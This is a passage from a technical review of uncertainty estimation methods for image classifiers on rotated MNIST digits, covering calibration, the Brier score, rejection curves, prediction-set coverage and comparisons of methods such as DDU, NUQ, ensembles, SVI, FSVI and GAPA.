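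The last layer of the small digit network would also allow a direct test of the saturation explanation. The derivative of output $k$ with respect to $w_{kj}$ is $h_j$, which is close to −1 or 1 when the unit is saturated. A score computed from the last-layer weights alone should therefore tend to rise for bright clothing, and its AUROC on Fashion-MNIST should move from 0.26 to above 0.5. The AUROC on rotated digits should change much less.

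## Does uncertainty rise where the classifier starts to misread rotated digits?

An uncertainty score can detect rotation perfectly without showing which rotated digits the classifier gets wrong. If every digit turned by 40 degrees gets the same high score and every upright digit gets a lower one, the score separates the two groups with an AUROC of 1. But it doesn't distinguish a rotated 4 that the classifier still labels correctly from one that it labels as a 9. A system that passes uncertain digits to a person needs a low score for the correctly labeled 4 and a high score for the mislabeled one.

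On digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees, the ensemble and NUQ are better than DDU at raising uncertainty where the classifier starts to misread them. On the SVHN test, however, DDU does better than the ensemble. Over wider ranges of angles, most methods become less certain as they make more errors, but their uncertainty rises too little.

Mixing digits rotated by different angles can make an uncertainty score look better at detecting misread digits than it is. Suppose that a classifier reads 95% of digits correctly at 15 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees, and that the score rises with the angle but depends on nothing else. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the score would separate misread digits from correctly read ones with an AUROC of 0.78, because most of the errors come from the 45-degree group, even though it would do no better than chance within either group.

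### Calibration, the Brier score and rejection

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Here are five invented rotated digits, from most to least confident:

| Digit | Confidence | Correct? | Accuracy on this digit and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 100% |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 100% |
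| C | 0.80 | no | 67% |
| D | 0.70 | yes | 75% |
| E | 0.55 | no | 60% |

The average confidence is 78% but the accuracy is only 60%, so the classifier is overconfident. The expected calibration error groups $N$ predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|.$$

With one bin above 0.75 and one below, the gaps are 0.22 and 0.125, and the weighted average is 0.18.

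The Brier score uses all ten probabilities. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, the score for one image is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

and lower is better. Suppose that digit C is a 4 and the classifier gives 0.8 to the 9 and 0.2 to the 4. The score is 0.128. If C were really a 9, it would be 0.008. A classifier that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 always scores 0.09, and one that is completely certain and wrong scores 0.2. A classifier that is always completely certain therefore does worse on average than equal probabilities once its accuracy drops below 55%. The network in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* reached that point just before 40 degrees.

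Rejection tests only the order of the scores. Without digit E, the accuracy in the table rises from 60% to 75%. Rejecting D as well lowers it to 67%, because D was right, whereas a perfect score would have rejected C and E and reached 100%. A more accurate classifier has an advantage here even if its uncertainty is no better. To remove that advantage, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) divides the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain:

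$$\frac{A(r) - A(0)}{1 - A(0)},$$

where $A(r)$ is the accuracy after rejecting a share $r$ of the images. Rejecting E gives 0.15/0.40, or 0.375.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of predictions by confidence. Subtracting 0.18 from all five confidences would make their average match the accuracy, but C would still rank above D. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) similarly found that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, made the confidences much better calibrated but didn't make rejection more effective. Ensembles did improve the ranking. A density score such as DDU's isn't a probability, so calibration and the Brier score don't apply to it, and only rejection allows a direct comparison with an ensemble.

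### Sorting the rotated digits

Kotelevskii and colleagues ran such a rejection test on the 10,000 rotated digits alone, before adding the SVHN photographs. They sorted the digits from most to least certain and plotted the accuracy as they included more of them, as in the last column of the table. Accuracy fell for every method as they included less certain digits, which is the minimum one would expect. NUQ's curve was distinctly higher than DDU's and comparable with the ensemble's. They published the plot but not the accuracy figures, and they didn't rank the two softmax baselines in their discussion.

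It is also unclear how much of the ensemble's good result comes from its uncertainty estimates. An ensemble usually classifies a little more accurately than one network, which raises its whole curve. NUQ can also classify images itself, so its curve could use different labels too. Kotelevskii and colleagues mention only "the model's predictions", which may mean that every curve uses the labels of the same single network. If so, all the curves end at the same accuracy and differ only in how each method orders the images. Otherwise, the normalised gain would be the fairer comparison.

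If the order is responsible, the reversal fits the explanation that the ensemble's score measures conflict between labels. This conflict is misleading in the SVHN test, but it is a useful sign that the classifier may have misread a rotated digit.

DDU has the opposite problem, because a rotated 4 gets a slightly higher density from being close to the 9s as well as the 4s. The digit therefore scores as more familiar just where the classifier is more likely to misread it. However, DDU uses softmax entropy to detect this kind of ambiguity, so ranking digits by density alone leaves out the part of the method meant for these cases.

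#### Why NUQ does well on both tests

NUQ's epistemic score combines the density $p$ of the training features with the variance $\sigma^2$ of the labels nearby. In logarithms,

$$\log U_e = \text{constant} + \tfrac12 \log \sigma^2 - \tfrac12 \log p.$$

If two rotated 4s have equal density, but the neighbours of one give the label 4 a probability of 0.95 and those of the other give it 0.6, the label variances are 0.0475 and 0.24. The second digit then gets a score 2.2 times as high, whereas DDU would score them equally. A fivefold difference in density would cancel this effect. Label variance should therefore hardly affect the SVHN test, where densities differ far more, but it can easily change the ranking of digits with similar densities.

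If NUQ estimated density with one Gaussian per class, this term is essentially the only difference between its ranking and DDU's. That would explain why the two methods tied on SVHN but differed here. If NUQ used kernels, its different density estimate could also have contributed.

Kotelevskii and colleagues left out the other part of NUQ's uncertainty, the estimated chance of error $1 - \max_k \hat p_k$. It would be 0.05 for one of these 4s and 0.40 for the other, so including it might well have improved the order further. Their rule for rejecting images does use both parts. Suppose that a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs $\lambda$. The system accepts an image if

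$$1 - \max_k \hat p_k + q\,\tau \le \lambda,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard error of the estimated probability and $q$ sets the degree of caution. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $q = 1.64$ and a top probability of 0.9, it accepts the image only if $\tau$ is below about 0.06. An image with the same label probabilities but fewer training neighbours has a larger $\tau$, and the system may reject it.

This rule has been tested only on artificial data. It helped where training points were sparse, but made predictions too cautious where the labels had no noise. Moderately rotated digits are unusual but have a clear correct label, so either effect could dominate.

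#### Evidence from photographs

Confidence also identified errors better than distance in a recent experiment on ordinary photographs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how well several scores ranked its 708 errors on 10,000 test images above its correct predictions. The AUROC was 0.923 for both maximum probability and entropy, but 0.822 for the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class. Combining all three gave 0.881, so adding the distance made the ranking worse. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting method may be partly responsible, because it optimises the predicted error probabilities rather than their order.

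The distance in that experiment is cruder than DDU's density because it ignores correlations between features, and the results come from a single training run without shifted images. Still, they show that DDU's weakness on rotated digits may have nothing to do with rotation, because an image can lie far from the centre of its class without being near another class.

Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. Using a threshold on entropy, 84.8% of the test images were accepted, and the classifier misread 2.05% of those. The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, so a threshold set on upright digits has no guarantee on images from a tilted scanner.

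Rejection also tends to become less effective as a shift grows. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and the system accepts the share $c$ of images with the highest confidence, ranking every correct prediction above every error would give an accuracy of $a/c$ on the accepted images, or 100% if $c$ is below $a$. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the actual accuracy fell further below this ideal as covariate shift increased. The tests included rotations of an artificial two-class dataset and tissue images from a different hospital. One reason is that no confidence threshold can catch an error made with full confidence. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a standard network that classifies a rotated 1 as a 2 with 100% confidence.

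### Calibration as the angle grows

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods on rotated and shifted digits. The methods had nearly the same accuracy, but their Brier scores differed clearly. Since the Brier score depends on both accuracy and confidence, the differences must come largely from how confident each method remained.

Good calibration on upright digits did not carry over to shifted digits. Temperature scaling fits its constant $T$ on held-out upright digits. On shifted digits, nearly every method except the plain single network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

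An example with two labels shows why one constant $T$ can't suit both upright and rotated digits. Suppose the logits differ by 4 on upright digits, which gives a confidence of 98%, and 98% of the predictions are correct. No correction is needed, so $T$ is 1. Now suppose the gap shrinks to 2 on rotated digits, which gives a confidence of 88%, but only 60% of the predictions are correct. Lowering the confidence to 60% would take a $T$ of 4.9, which would cut the confidence on upright digits to 69%.

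Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces each weight with a normal distribution and learns its mean and variance. Ovadia and colleagues averaged the predictions from 300 random draws of the weights. SVI was the least accurate method on upright digits, but it had the best Brier score under strong shift, and its lead there was much larger than its deficit on upright digits. It was the least confident method overall, and its high-confidence predictions were the most accurate.

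SVI's high accuracy above a fixed confidence threshold doesn't prove that it is better at ranking its errors. A method with low confidence puts fewer images above the threshold and may look accurate there for that reason alone. Comparing the methods after each had rejected the same share of images would remove this effect. The result also seems specific to small problems. SVI was hard to train on ImageNet, and deep ensembles did best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the order of methods on MNIST does not reflect their order on other datasets.

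### Sets of possible digits

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) reused these predictions in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* to check whether the right digit was at least among the likely ones. For each image, they took the smallest set of digits whose probabilities add up to 95% or more. If a classifier gives 60% to the 4, 30% to the 9 and 6% to the 7, the set is 4, 9 and 7. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right digit, and width is the average number of digits in a set. Ideally, the sets grow as the digits rotate, so that coverage stays at 95%.

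At 15 degrees, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. SVI's prediction sets already contained more than two digits on average, but those of most other methods had barely grown, so their coverage stayed high because their predictions were still accurate. At larger angles, coverage fell similarly for all the methods. Beyond about 120 degrees, coverage recovered and the sets shrank again, probably because symmetric digits look nearly upright as they approach a half-turn.

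The table shows results for five of the seven methods, averaged over rotations from 15 to 180 degrees. On upright digits, coverage was above 99% for all of them.

| Method | Width, upright | Width, rotated | Coverage, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.03 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.06 | 2.27 | 0.52 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.04 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| Dropout | 1.06 | 2.33 | 0.55 |
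| SVI | 1.55 | 4.85 | 0.71 |

The ensemble's prediction sets doubled in size, so its uncertainty rose, but the sets missed the right digit almost half the time. They would have had to grow far more to reach 95% coverage.

SVI's higher coverage comes mostly from larger sets. Its sets contain on average 2.77 more digits than the ensemble's and include the right one 20 percentage points more often. Adding 2.77 random digits to the ensemble's sets would raise its coverage by about 17 points, since those sets miss the right digit 48% of the time and leave out an average of 7.9 digits. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over all the angles, but it suggests that SVI's uncertainty better reflects its errors on rotated digits, while SVI is not much better at identifying the right digit.

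### Newer Bayesian methods

SVI controls the uncertainty of the weights, which affects the predictions only indirectly. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, FSVI, that controls the uncertainty of the outputs instead. During training, FSVI runs the network on extra images, called context images, and penalises it if its outputs on them differ from a very uncertain prior. The network thus learns to be uncertain about images unlike its training data.

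A comparison on rotated MNIST included FSVI and three other models. FSVI's Brier score worsened the least as the rotation angle increased, and its entropy was significantly higher than the others'. Together, these results show that FSVI's extra uncertainty was appropriate on average, which a rise in entropy alone would not show.

The choice of context images can matter a lot. When Rudner and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits, FSVI's AUROC for detecting the digits was 0.962 with random single-colour images as context and 0.998 with Japanese characters, compared with 0.892 for a deep ensemble. Japanese characters resemble MNIST digits much more than single-colour images do, so part of the gain comes from training with context images similar to the test images.

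*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to a network after training. Its method, GAPA, uses Gaussian processes as activation functions, as Popescu and colleagues did, but sets the mean of each process to the original activation function. This leaves the network's mean outputs and accuracy unchanged. Each activation also gains a variance, which is larger for unfamiliar inputs, and the remaining layers pass it on to the logits.

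GAPA's negative log-likelihood on rotated test digits, $-\ln p$ for the probability $p$ of the right digit, was competitive overall and better than that of most of the other methods at large angles. The MNIST comparisons include the unmodified network, dropout, an ensemble, DDU and several Laplace approximations, which estimate how much the weights could vary without spoiling the fit to the training data.

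Since GAPA doesn't change the predicted digits, its advantage at large angles must come from lower confidence. Raising the probability of the right digit from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the negative log-likelihood for that image from 4.6 to 2.3, even if the prediction is still wrong. The lower confidence makes results slightly worse on upright digits, where the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.068 to 0.072–0.073, depending on the version, and the calibration error rose from 0.005 to 0.013–0.016. The ensemble's calibration error on upright digits was 0.038.

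MetricBNN, a newer method presented in *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), also estimates uncertainty after ordinary training. Its log-likelihood was competitive up to 30 degrees but dropped at larger rotations. The paper attributes the drop to some digits becoming impossible to distinguish, but that affects every method, so it can't explain why MetricBNN stopped being competitive.

All three papers report averages by angle. A method can do well on these averages by becoming less confident about every digit at a large angle, including the ones it still reads correctly. Sorting the digits at a single angle by uncertainty, as Kotelevskii and colleagues did for a narrow range of angles, would show whether the misread ones have the highest uncertainty. GAPA would suit this test because it keeps the original network's predictions, so any difference between its rejection curve and the original network's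 would come only from the order in which digits are rejected.
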